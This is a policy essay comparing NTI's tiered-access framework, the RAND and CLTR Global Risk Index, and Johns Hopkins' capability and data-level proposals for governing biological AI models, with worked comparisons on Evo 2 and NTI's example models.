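The skill needed to use a biological tool can fall even when the tool doesn't change. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven AI agents built on language models could choose and operate biological tools. The agents managed the first steps, which fall well short of completing a dangerous design, and Lee and colleagues recommend targeted tests of whether agents can do the design work too. But if an agent can run a tool that once required a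 specialist, more people can use it. The Index's availability score might not reflect this change if assessors consider only whether people can download the tool, but a score for skill should.

Red lines and funding conditions would bring RAND closer to a rule on release than the Index does. For example, a funder could refuse to support work above a certain severity unless the researchers accepted extra oversight. But to apply such a line to a model's release, someone would first have to show that the model makes a severe modification easier. The risk-scoring tool covers only five viral functions, so it would not help with a model that raised some other concern.

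### The Risk Index Observatory

The Index assessed the field at a single point in time. Since then, according to Zakaria's slides, researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of those viruses worked in the laboratory. RAND considers existing assessments useful but mostly static and descriptive. It wants to replace the one-off Index with the Risk Index Observatory (RIO), a platform that would assess new tools as they appear.

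Under RAND's plan, the observatory would eventually search the web automatically for new biological design tools. It would use a language model specialised in the subject to do an initial screening of their technical descriptions and suggest which tools experts should review first. The assessments would cover each tool's capabilities, accessibility and potential for misuse. They would also identify sectors and regions that need closer attention, and governments would get early warning of new high-risk capabilities.

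Automation would address the Index's most obvious practical limit, that experts had time to score only 57 tools. But if the language model ranks a tool too low, experts may never look at it. RAND could check for this error by having experts review a random sample of the low-ranked tools.

RAND would publish general summaries and charts on a public website, and intends to share the more detailed dashboards and assessments only with trusted government audiences. Restricting access makes sense for information that could lead someone to the most dangerous tools, but university scientists, journal editors and most funders would see only the summaries and charts, even though they make many of the decisions about release.

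RAND also proposes an "RIO calculator" for developers. They would enter a model's characteristics and how they plan to deploy it, and the calculator would return a self-assessment of risk and point to voluntary safeguards and other guidance. RAND does not intend the result to serve as a safety certificate.

The calculator could be the part of RAND's work most useful to an ordinary developer. A university group can't use the Index to quickly assess a model it has just finished, and under NTI's guidance the group has to weigh several features by judgement. If all developers answered the same questions in a calculator, their assessments might at least be more consistent.

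On 25 August 2026, RAND was still describing the observatory as a project in development.

### What RAND now recommends on access

RAND's general advice goes further than the Index. In August 2026 it published a strategy with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the measures include managing access to information, making weapon materials harder to obtain, detecting signs of misuse early and deterring would-be attackers. The strategy recommends protecting biological tools and datasets, including some that contribute to current medical advances.

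Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies already restrict many of their tools and much of their data because these are proprietary. She is more concerned about open-source tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes. She supports large new projects to produce the biological data that scientists need to cure diseases, combined with tiered access so that the datasets most relevant to misuse go to legitimate scientists.

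Guerra's comment about tiers concerns data and includes no levels or criteria that developers could apply to a model. But it commits her to the principle that some biological resources should be harder to get than others, which does not follow from a Red rating alone. She also said that most of the dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed. If she is right, there is still time to decide on restrictions before the most worrying tools exist.

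RAND researchers Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) also compared safeguards in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*. They collected proposals from many sources, judged them by feasibility and likely impact, and chose seven strategies to develop first. One is to filter the inputs and outputs of biological design tools with classifiers, which are programs that sort material into types. Another is to check a design's metadata or audit logs before a company makes the DNA.

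The seven recommendations do not include managed access, but the filters would depend on it in practice because users can remove them from a downloaded model. A developer who added filters to a high-risk tool would therefore have a strong reason to keep its weights private.

### What assessors can learn from published descriptions

The Index relies largely on what people have written about the tools. CLTR had argued for this approach earlier, in advice aimed at the UK government. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues proposed assessments that draw on scientific literature and consultation as an effective and feasible alternative to testing each model directly. Two of the four CLTR researchers who wrote it, Richard Moulange and Cassidy Nelson, later co-wrote the Index.

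Relying on written evidence is reasonable for a first screening. A small team can read about dozens of tools in several branches of biology without installing them all or producing a hazardous design to see whether it would work. Zakaria presents the Index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, including computational tests.

However, scientists write papers about what they set out to achieve. A paper on a vaccine design tool will report how well the tool helps with vaccines. If the tool also has an ability that could be misused, but nobody looked for it, an assessor who relies on the paper may miss it. The assessor may also overrate a tool, since one that performed well in its developers' own tests may do badly on other problems.

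If assessors rate a weak tool Red, testing will reveal the mistake, though it will take some time and money, but a dangerous tool that they rate Green may never be tested. Testing a few Green tools in each round would show how often assessors miss a dangerous one.

Developers might also change how they describe their models, because a full description that includes the risks gives an assessor more grounds for a high score than a short, positive one. This matters little while a Red rating has no direct consequences. If funders or regulators began to attach restrictions to it, developers would benefit from vague descriptions, and assessors would need access to the model itself.

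### Ratings that outsiders cannot check

The published Index does not identify the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate precaution, because a list of the most concerning tools, most of them free to download, could help people who want to misuse them. They followed the same practice in their own paper.

The precaution makes research harder. Manlangit and colleagues had to build a substitute list to study how the United States and the United Kingdom govern the protein engineering tools in the Index. They started with 361 protein engineering models in a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, and traced 42 to American institutions and 11 to British ones. Their list lacks the influential tools ESM3, which the dataset classes as a general-purpose model, and ProteinMPNN, which the dataset omits. They acknowledge that their list is only a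 proxy for the one RAND and CLTR used.

Without the names, outside scientists can examine the method but can't repeat the scoring to check whether the assessors misunderstood a particular tool or treated similar tools differently. A developer can't learn from the published results whether their own model is Red, so the rating can't lead them to change how they share it unless someone contacts them privately.

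The observatory's restricted dashboards might give governments the details they need, but they would not provide independent scrutiny. To get some scrutiny without naming the tools, RAND and CLTR could ask a second group of experts to score a sample under a confidentiality agreement, then publish how often the two groups agreed. They could also privately tell each developer its tool's rating and let it correct factual mistakes.

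### Why availability is a poor guide to release

A rating meant to find today's most urgent problems should include availability. If two tools have the same dangerous ability and only one is free to download, a government with a small staff should probably look at that one first. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly assigns risk tiers based on capability, accessibility and potential consequences.

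The same score can mislead a developer who has not yet released a tool. A model on a private computer scores low on availability because nobody else can get it. If the developer takes the low combined rating as permission to publish the model, publishing it removes the reason for that rating. In the invented example above, the tool would have been rated Amber while the university group could still withhold the weights, and Red only after the group had released them.

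Maturity creates a milder version of the problem. An unfinished tool may rate low because it is hard to use or nobody has tested it properly, but other people can finish the work after a full release.

A tool's colour can therefore also reflect an access decision its developer has already made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that Google DeepMind limits its protein design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers. A tool with identical abilities and freely available weights would score higher on availability. Because the restriction lowers AlphaProteo's score, that score does not show that Google DeepMind could safely publish the system.

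Carter and Butchello avoid this problem, because in NTI's framework the current degree of access does not lower a tool's risk level.

RAND's method could support release decisions with a small change. An assessor could score an unreleased tool as if it were already released, with public weights and working software. The planned calculator may make this easy, since its inputs will include deployment choices. A developer could run it once for an API and once for full release, then compare the results. Until RAND offers a way to do this, a developer who wants to use the Index to choose an NTI risk level should rely on its questions about capability and ignore the colours.

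## The Johns Hopkins proposal: a few dangerous capabilities and the data behind them

RAND scores tools for any ability that could help someone cause biological harm. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security instead wants governments to deal first with the few abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, and to leave almost all other biological models and data open.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security chose these capabilities by working backwards. Its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024), sent to the US AI Safety Institute, says a government should first decide which outcomes it most wants to prevent, then work out which capabilities would make those outcomes possible and which data would give a model those capabilities.

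### Why pandemics come first

*AIxBio*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's overview of its work, names two harms that governments should address at a minimum. One is AI making it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories. The other is AI helping someone create a new pathogen, or a new variant of an old one, that could start a pandemic. Both also cover similar outbreaks among animals and plants.

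Pannu and colleagues put pandemics first because a pandemic can keep growing and force governments into containment measures that do damage of their own. They accept that toxins and pathogens that don't spread between people can also harm large groups, but that harm has a natural limit. They acknowledge that this priority differs from ordinary biosafety practice, which pays more attention to smaller accidents because they are more common.

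In *Bioinfohazards*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Pannu said that terrorist groups and individuals are more of a concern than governments. A state that released a pandemic virus would have to vaccinate its own population first, which would be hard to do unnoticed. Pannu thinks even minor barriers would make a difference to terrorist groups and individuals, because anyone can now download most of the relevant data anonymously.

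The Center also wants binding rules. By 2024 many developers had signed Responsible AI x Biodesign, a statement promising to evaluate their models before release. Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed the promise but noted that nobody relies on voluntary agreements alone to protect human research subjects or keep live Ebola virus contained. Developers are under pressure to publish quickly, often know little about biosecurity, and have no standard tests to use. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted the rules to cover both private companies and government-funded laboratories.

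### What makes a capability "of concern"

Pannu and colleagues prioritize capabilities that could "enable, accelerate, or simplify the creation of transmissible biological constructs" that might lead to a pandemic. They start from a May 2024 US policy that lists the kinds of life sciences experiments needing special review, and give examples of corresponding AI capabilities for each. They would test first for those that match the policy's Category 2, which covers work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic.

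The list in the Johns Hopkins proposal is meant to be illustrative, so it has no fixed number of entries. The Center's reply to the AI Safety Institute names five capabilities that experts considered particularly concerning. One is designing new virus subtypes that can evade immunity. Another is using a pathogen's genetic data to model how a disease spreads. Epidemiologists also do this to protect people, so a capability on the list can still be worth having.

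In May 2025 Pannu and colleagues judged that researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of their examples, the design of viruses that evade immunity. Several others were under active development.

Many biosecurity rules apply to a list of named pathogens. Pannu and colleagues think such lists are still useful for controlling physical samples but would work badly for AI. Biotechnologists increasingly take parts from one organism to give another a new trait, and a model might help with that even if no listed pathogen is involved. A list can also make officials less watchful for new dangers. But anyone can check whether a virus is on a list, while finding out whether a model has a capability of concern requires testing it, and there are few established tests.

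### Which models would need an evaluation

The Center wants only some biological models tested. Its researchers have described which models need scrutiny in three main documents, and have changed the criteria each time. The most recent is a paper by Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*.

| | Amount of computation | Training data | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
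| *Science* article, August 2024 | Very large, for example above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, on very large quantities of biological data | Especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible, with a lower minimum of computation | Not a trigger, but what the evaluation would look for |
| Reply to the AI Safety Institute, December 2024 | Above 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Highly sensitive biological data | Developer claims that the model has a capability of concern |
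| Hanke and colleagues, June 2026 | Not a trigger | Any data at BDL-1 to BDL-4 | Developer can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern |

Any one trigger would be enough. The example threshold in the *Science* article was a thousand times higher than the one in the December reply. Halstead knew of only three biological models above the lower threshold, so the higher one would probably have covered none of them.

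The 2026 paper drops computation as a trigger. This fits a point the Center had already made in its reply, that the most dangerous biological model might be a small one with an unusual ability. But computation was also the most objective trigger, because a developer can count the operations in a training run. Experts may disagree about what an unfinished model can "reasonably" be expected to do.

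The capability trigger in the December reply was simple to apply. If a developer announced that a model could predict how viruses evade immunity, the model would have been subject to scrutiny without anyone having to test it first. But a developer could avoid the trigger by claiming less, and the same weakness affects RAND's reading of published descriptions.

### How the tests would work

Each capability on the list is described broadly. Pannu and colleagues want governments and developers to turn it into a test that suits a particular type of model, and to decide in advance what result would be unacceptable and how they would respond. Pannu and colleagues don't set any of these thresholds themselves. In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues gave an example of a test for a future AI system that runs laboratory robots. Testers could ask it to make a harmless microbe and measure what percentage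 of the steps it completed without human help.

Some of the tests may already exist. Developers routinely measure how well their models predict the effects of mutations using ProteinGym, a benchmark that includes 217 sets of laboratory measurements. The Center suggests using the results for viral proteins as a safety test for every model that can generate sequences or structures. This would take little extra work, and it would make a dangerous ability harder to hide, because developers who want to impress other scientists have a reason to publish high scores.

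Reused benchmarks would not cover every dangerous capability. No responsible developer measures how well a model helps people get around security checks, so the Center says some capabilities will need new tests. It also wants evaluators to consider what a model could do when combined with other models, chatbots or automated laboratories.

Like Halstead, the Center worries that testers might produce a new hazardous design, so it advises against trying to get a model to generate one. It prefers proxy tests, such as asking the model to design changes to a harmless microbe, and would keep the detailed results private.

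### What would follow a bad result

In the 2024 *Science* article, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed giving a US federal agency the power to require an independent evaluation of a model before its release and to impose safety measures if necessary. Officials would start with "a presumption toward openness", but if the results were bad enough, they could limit who may use the model or require the developer to offer it only through an API.

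The Center's reply was more specific about release and recommended government guidelines to prevent developers from openly publishing the code, data or weights of a model that has a capability of concern. The same would apply to a model that someone could readily modify to gain one, for instance by fine-tuning it on highly sensitive data. A good test result would therefore not justify full release if a little further training could change the result.

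Such models would go under managed access, with checks as strict as each model's risks and benefits warrant. The Center does not consider keeping a model closed a safeguard in itself, because companies often do so for commercial reasons and users can still get around the model's protections. As a last resort, the developer would not deploy the model.

None of this is in force. Hanke and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that neither universities nor companies were legally required to reduce the risk of misuse of biological AI models. They also cite an analysis of more than 1,100 such models, which found that fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards.

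### Should governments wait until they know more?

Bloomfield and colleagues conceded in 2024 that the models of the time might not be able to contribute substantially to creating a pandemic pathogen. A critic could therefore object that governments should understand what the models can do before regulating them, because rules based on guesses could delay vaccines and drugs to prevent a harm that may never happen.

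They replied that waiting is risky because progress is hard to predict and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. They also argued that scientists could already produce good data on what makes pathogens dangerous, and would soon be able to produce more of it at lower cost. Since then, researchers have used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, which makes the concern less speculative.

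Evaluation can also supply the missing knowledge. Pannu and colleagues point out that even finding that the vast majority of models lack these capabilities would be extremely informative. This argument is strong for rules that only require a test, but weaker for restrictions on data, which would burden virologists before anyone had established which data matter. The Center's researchers respond that some developers are already guessing which data to restrict. Pannu wrote in a post quoted by Euronews (2026) that there is "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks".

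Others have argued that checks on DNA orders are enough, since a digital design is harmless until somebody makes it. Bloomfield and colleagues support such checks, but replied that no country legally required them in 2024 and that the checks could not catch every attempt. The American policy of November 2026 closes only part of that gap.

### Five levels of pathogen data

The Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) classify data by what a model could learn from them. Bloomfield and colleagues say in their February 2026 technical paper that these levels don't correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar names. For example, an experiment in a biosafety level 3 laboratory does not necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

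| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered by the levels below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they can infect | Identity accreditation |
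| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses from families likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread and how severe the disease is | Use approval |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Pre-screening |

The technical safeguards build up from level to level. At BDL-1, the data provider would log who uses the data, limit how much they can take at once and watch for unusual behaviour. BDL-2 would add physical security keys and hidden markers that help trace a leak. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work inside a secure computing environment. The technical paper gives little detail on the access labels, so a regulator would still have to decide, for example, how pre-screening differs from use approval.

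If a laboratory sequenced a virus found in wild animals, the sequences alone would be BDL-1. If the laboratory also measured which species the virus can infect, the combined data might be BDL-2. If the virus belonged to a family likely to infect humans and the measurements concerned how it spreads, the data might be BDL-3. The higher levels differ from BDL-1 mainly by including functional data such as these measurements, which show what a sequence does.

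The rules would apply only to newly created data, so everything already public would stay public. The host of *The Cognitive Revolution* said about 1% of data would face extra restrictions.

BDL-1 nevertheless covers a lot of ordinary virology. Eukaryotes include plants, so someone who sequences a new tomato virus would have to put the data under managed access. That seems out of place in a proposal about pandemics. BDL-1 is also broader than the definition in the Center's 2024 reply, which treated data as highly sensitive only if they concerned both a potential pandemic pathogen and a worrying property. The burden might be small for many virologists, since GISAID users already register to see virus sequences, but it would be new for those who post their data on open databases.

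Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels as preliminary. They want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write precise rules for which viral families, types of data and quantities belong at each level.

### An exception for outbreaks

During an outbreak, scientists need the data that the higher levels would restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak.

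*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the University of Virginia academic who also wrote about promotion committees, argues that this exception would be hardest to apply when it was most needed. Researchers shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks they were studying how the virus enters human cells, and vaccine makers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of those data might have been BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel would have had to decide, while the scale of the threat was still unclear, whether to release them.

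The author supports the framework and wants the exception to work quickly, without a committee. One way would be to automatically exempt data on any newly discovered human virus for a few months, unless the board objected. That would protect the early response to an outbreak, but it would also make some of the most sensitive data permanently public.

### Trusted research environments

The secure systems for BDL-3 and BDL-4 data are called trusted research environments. Researchers send in code to analyse the data there, rather than downloading the data as they would from an ordinary database.

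An approved user would first sign an agreement on how the data will be used. The user's code would then run on isolated computers, and only results that passed a safety check could leave them. Health researchers already work this way. In the podcast interview, Pannu described OpenSAFELY, a British platform that lets researchers analyse clinical data covering 95% of the UK population without seeing the private records.

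Training an AI model in such an environment creates a further problem, because anyone who took the weights away could use the model without supervision and might be able to recover some of the training data. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want the environment to bar researchers from exporting the raw weights of models trained on "high-hazard content". For other models, it could require safety evaluations before export.

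The Johns Hopkins proposal doesn't specify exactly which data count as high-hazard, but it introduces trusted research environments only at BDL-3. If the rule covered everything at BDL-4, a developer who trained a model on BDL-4 data could not release it in full or let approved users download it, regardless of how the model performed in testing. This would be stricter than NTI's access table, under which a user with a vetted project can obtain the weights even at the highest risk level.

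These environments would be hard to build. Existing ones were not designed for training large AI models, which would need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Checking the results is also harder than it is with health records. Checkers of medical studies look for details that could identify a patient, but with a biological model they might have to judge whether a new sequence is dangerous. The Center warned in its 2024 reply that this may be impossible without further computer analysis or laboratory work.

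### What data controls could mean for open models

Data controls might allow developers to release more models openly. Someone who wants to add a dangerous ability to a published model needs its weights, computing power and suitable data. The weights are already public and the computing power is often affordable, so the data is what a government can still control. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that properly securing the data needed for harmful fine-tuning would make open release less worrying.

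This would suit academic developers. They could keep publishing weights, which their universities reward, and would not have to run an API or vet users. The burden would fall on the smaller number of laboratories that produce sensitive pathogen data. Those data are expensive and take expertise to produce, so an attacker could not easily replace them.

However, the framework does not cover existing data, and Hanke and colleagues warn of a significant risk that people will fine-tune open models on sensitive data that are already online. Data controls would become useful gradually, as new experiments produced better data than what is now public. Until then, they would be a poor reason to publish the weights of a model that could become dangerous if trained on existing public data. The Center's researchers have not suggested that data controls should replace limits on access to such models.

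### Are virus sequences enough?

The higher levels are based on the assumption that functional data are particularly important for dangerous capabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues reason that processes in cells and whole animals are too complex and noisy for a model to predict from genetic sequences alone. To learn what makes a virus spread, for example, a model would need measurements of how different versions spread.

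Experiments in which developers left viral data out of ESM3 and Evo 2 show that training data affect what a model can do with viruses. But the developers left out sequences, or material related to them, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether functional data matter more than sequences.

Other evidence suggests that models can learn a lot from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Some of these researchers also took part in a study that fine-tuned Evo 2 on the sequences of viruses that infect humans. This made the model better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity, even though functional data are supposed to be important for this kind of trait.

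The Center had noted a related doubt in its 2024 reply, citing a study of OpenFold, a structure predictor. Removing broad categories of protein shapes from OpenFold's training data had little effect on how well it predicted those shapes. The result shows that a model can sometimes predict what its developers left out of the training data, although predicting a protein's shape is different from predicting how a virus behaves in a person.

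Bloomfield and colleagues say their framework would need revision if models could generalise well enough from large amounts of sequence data. Revising it would be difficult because stricter controls would have to extend down to BDL-1, where a vast amount of data is already public and health agencies most need to share new data quickly.

Functional data could still be worth restricting if they made a dangerous model better. But the argument for open models works only if people can't produce a dangerous model without the restricted data, and the evidence so far does not establish this. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic tests of how including or excluding particular datasets changes a model's capabilities. Such tests should come before anyone relies on data controls to justify releasing a model.

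### From testing before release to review before development

The Center's researchers have since turned to an earlier stage. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, testimony to a House subcommittee in December 2025, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, define the capabilities of concern and update them at least every six months. CAISI would also develop ways to evaluate models before development and before release. The White House's science office would create a formal framework for controlling biological data.

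Pannu's testimony, given in a personal capacity and not for the university, is milder on enforcement than the 2024 *Science* article. Pannu links test results to safety standards, and suggests that the code or weights of a future model able to design working viruses of many kinds might have to be kept private. But Pannu does not repeat the article's request for an agency that can impose safety measures on a model before release.

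In June 2026, Hanke and colleagues proposed starting the review earlier. If a model meets either trigger in the last row of the table above, developers and funders would weigh its risks and benefits before anyone builds it. Many biological models are designed for a specific purpose, so a team that sets out to predict immune escape can discuss the danger before training begins. A chatbot, by contrast, may acquire a dangerous ability that nobody intended.

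An early review also leaves more options. The team can still remove sensitive data from the training set, or include the cost of an API in its grant application. It can agree in advance to offer the model only through managed access if tests later show a certain ability. In the worst case, reviewers could recommend that nobody build the model. CLTR and RAND Europe had already recommended that developers and funders use the Global Risk Index's questions at this stage, although they wrote those questions for finished tools.

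The review would raise a model's risk score if the developer planned to publish the weights and lower it if the developer planned to offer only an API. This avoids the problem with RAND's availability score, which ignores a developer's plans.

The reviews would be voluntary at first. Hanke and colleagues would make them mandatory for models that could pose pandemic-level harms, but only after trials showed the process to be useful and practical. They have no scoring system yet. They also accept that slow or inconsistent reviews could push developers towards places with weaker oversight.

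The Johns Hopkins researchers expect only a small fraction of models to need a review, but their data trigger may require reviews of many more. It applies to any training data at BDL-1 or above and isn't limited to new data. A general protein model trained on a standard public collection would probably qualify, because such collections contain proteins from viruses that infect animals and plants. Its developers could avoid the review by removing those proteins, and the trigger may be partly meant to encourage this. Starting the trigger at BDL-2 would exempt most general models, but a model trained solely on human virus sequences would then need a review only if its developers expected it to have a capability of concern.

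## The same models under all three proposals

Anyone can apply the published criteria from NTI, RAND and Johns Hopkins to the same model and compare the results. The table has two columns for Johns Hopkins because its researchers want tests for models and separate controls on data.

| | NTI framework | Global Risk Index (RAND and CLTR) | Johns Hopkins: models | Johns Hopkins: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
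| What the tiers sort | Access to a tool, at four risk levels | Tools, by need for action | No tiers, only models with and without a capability of concern | New pathogen data, from BDL-0 to BDL-4 |
| What triggers a stricter tier | Misuse-relevant capability, plus NTI's three risk factors | Misuse-relevant capability, combined with maturity and availability | An expected capability of concern or training data at BDL-1 or above (for a review), then a bad test result | What a model could learn from the data |
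| Evidence needed | The developer's comparison of the tool with NTI's misuse scenarios | Experts' reading of published descriptions | The planned data and purpose, then test results | The kind of virus and the kind of measurement |
| When the check happens | Before release, and preferably before training | After a tool appears, then periodically | Before development and again before release | Before a laboratory collects the data |
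| What follows | Checks on users and limits on sharing | Deeper assessment for Red, case-by-case follow-up for Amber | Managed access or, as a last resort, no deployment | Limits on who may use the data, and where |

The checks come at different points, so a single model could go through all of them. Bloomfield and colleagues want the head of a laboratory to classify pathogen data before the experiments begin. A developer who planned to train on those data would go through the Johns Hopkins review and later choose an NTI risk level for the finished model. RAND's assessors would probably find the model once it was public.

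*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes NTI's framework and the data levels as complementary approaches to one problem. They are complementary in timing, but a developer could still get conflicting answers from them about whether to publish a particular model.

### Where the proposals agree

All three institutions expect most tools to remain widely available. Carter and Butchello think fewer tools will belong at NTI's levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels. Bloomfield and colleagues put the vast majority of biological data at BDL-0. Even among the leading tools, the Index found that about half needed no immediate action.

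But NTI and Johns Hopkins mean different things by "available". NTI would have developers check the identity of everyone who downloads a level 2 tool, while Johns Hopkins would let anyone download a model that raises no pandemic concern. Both think a scientist who is willing to give their name should be able to use most tools.

All three proposals would also let legitimate researchers use the sensitive models. "Legitimate researchers should have access," Pannu told Axios, though she objected to posting data where nobody can track who downloads it. NTI includes a way to get access to the full model at every risk level, and Guerra of RAND wants the most sensitive datasets to go to legitimate scientists. Providing this access could be difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues point to the committees at the US National Institutes of Health that screen requests for human genetic data, which can take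 months to decide.

Under all three proposals, developers would consider risk before training. Carter and Butchello suggest that a team expecting to build a level 3 or 4 tool plan for an API from the start. Pannu and colleagues want developers to disclose, before training or testing a relevant model, what safety measures a bad result would require. Hanke and colleagues would add a formal review before training, and CLTR and RAND Europe recommend using the Index's questions at that stage too.

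All three groups expect to revise their tiers. Carter and Butchello intend the access table to last while the guidance on risk levels changes. Bloomfield and colleagues want their proposed data board to revisit its rules regularly, and RAND would continuously update the platform it is building. But moving a published model to a stricter tier would not restrict the copies people already have.

### Three models to compare

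Comparing how the proposals treat three models shows how much they agree. The first is Evo 2, a general genome model whose developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. The second is NTI's level 3 example, which designs variants of a gene therapy virus. The third is NTI's level 4 example, which is trained on data about high-risk pathogens and new laboratory data.

NTI published the ratings for its two examples. The results marked "inferred" come from applying the published criteria, and the institutions might reach different conclusions.

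| Model | NTI | Global Risk Index | Johns Hopkins: models | Johns Hopkins: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Level 2 or 3 (inferred) | Green or Amber (inferred) | No review under the 2026 criteria (inferred) | BDL-0 (inferred) |
| Gene therapy model | Level 3 (published) | Amber if public (inferred) | Review before development (inferred) | BDL-1 or BDL-3 (inferred) |
| High-risk pathogen model | Level 4 (published) | Red if public (inferred) | Review, testing and probably managed access (inferred) | BDL-3 or BDL-4 (inferred) |

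### The high-risk pathogen model

The proposals agree most closely on the pathogen model, which NTI put at its highest level. The Johns Hopkins criteria would require a review before development started, both because of the data and because the developers could reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern. The genomes alone would be BDL-1 if they came from viruses. Measurements of how variants spread or cause disease would probably raise the dataset to BDL-3. If the viruses came from families with pandemic potential and some variants were worse than known natural strains, the data would be BDL-4.

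RAND's assessors would presumably score the model highly for capability. Its colour rating would also depend on who could access it, so a version kept on its developers' computers might be rated only Amber.

The institutions would still treat the same user differently. A vaccine researcher with a verified project could receive the weights under NTI's table. If the developers had trained the model inside a trusted research environment, the Johns Hopkins rule on high-hazard content could require her to work there.

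Agreement on this model is also weak evidence that the criteria are sound, because the model has nearly every warning sign and almost any sensible method would flag it. Evo 2 and the gene therapy model are harder tests because each has only some of the signs.

### Evo 2

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a model with 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The DNA came from bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), eukaryotes and phages (viruses that infect bacteria). The developers released the weights, code and training data under an open-source licence.

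Evo 2 closely matches NTI's level 2 example, a large general model with no experimental validation. Anthony Costa of NVIDIA, one of Evo 2's developers, says in Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* that it "generalizes across more known biology than any other model to date". But NTI's example is also highly general, so generality alone shouldn't move Evo 2 above level 2.

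According to The Microbiologist, researchers used Evo 2 to design DNA with chosen patterns of accessibility, which affect whether a cell can switch on particular genes. In laboratory tests, the patterns appeared as planned in mouse and human cells. ScienceBlog reports that 16 AI-designed phage genomes, about 5.6% of the designs, produced viruses that replicated and suppressed their target bacteria.

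The DNA accessibility designs have little to do with any of NTI's misuse scenarios. The phages are more relevant because they are complete working viruses, although they can't infect people. NTI's guidance would support placing the model at either level 2 or level 3. A cautious developer might treat the phages as evidence of a broader ability to design viruses and choose level 3. Another could argue that NTI's risk factors matter only to the extent that a tool has misuse-relevant capabilities, and keep the model at level 2.

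At both levels, NTI would have the developers check who was downloading the weights. Brixi and colleagues had released everything publicly almost a year before NTI published its framework.

The Johns Hopkins data levels are more permissive here. BDL-1 begins with viruses that infect eukaryotes, which Brixi and colleagues excluded from Evo 2's training data, so those data are BDL-0. The match is not a coincidence, since Bloomfield and colleagues cite the Evo 2 paper in defining BDL-1, and Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard of Stanford co-wrote both papers.

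Evo 2 would also avoid the review that Hanke and colleagues proposed, unless its developers expected it to have a capability of concern. The Center's December 2024 criteria would have led to a different result, because Evo 2 passed their computation threshold, according to Pannu and colleagues. The Center also advised against openly publishing a model that someone could readily modify to gain a capability of concern. That advice might apply to Evo 2 whatever its training data.

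The Index doesn't name the tools it scored, as Manlangit and colleagues note, so we don't know whether or how RAND scored these models. Evo 2 would score high on availability. Its capability score would depend on whether the assessors gave more weight to the viruses missing from its training data or to the working phages.

A university group with a model like Evo 2 could follow the 2026 Johns Hopkins criteria and publish the weights for anyone, or follow NTI and require users to register first. Publishing the weights openly is reasonable only if leaving the viruses out of the training data also keeps the model from gaining dangerous abilities.

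### The gene therapy model

The model in NTI's level 3 example designs variants of adeno-associated virus (AAV) that can get past patients' immunity. AAV is not known to cause disease, and in nature it needs help from another virus to reproduce.

NTI's rating appears to rest more on what the model does than on the virus it works with. The closest scenarios on NTI's list concern viruses "with significant weaponization or harm potential", which hardly describes AAV. A developer who applied the scenarios word for word might have chosen a lower level.

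A strict reading of the data levels has the opposite effect. AAV infects people, so its sequences are at least BDL-1. BDL-3 covers data from which a model could learn how viruses from families likely to infect humans evade immunity. The gene therapy model has learned this for AAV, so by that definition its training data are BDL-3.

Bloomfield and colleagues' examples of BDL-3 data suggest a lower level. They mostly involve functional data, such as measurements of how well a variant avoids antibodies, but NTI's description of the model mentions only genomes. Classifying the data by type would therefore put them in BDL-1, while classifying them by what a model could learn from them would put them in BDL-3. Bloomfield and colleagues expected the two methods to agree because they assumed that models need functional data to learn traits like antibody evasion.

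If a laboratory created such data after the rules took effect, BDL-3 would be a heavy burden for gene therapy research, because scientists would have to work inside a secure computing environment and might not be able to take their trained model out. Yet the data levels are mainly meant to prevent pandemics, and a virus that can't reproduce unaided is unlikely to cause one. The literal reading therefore rates the data as more hazardous than the model's purpose or the virus suggests.

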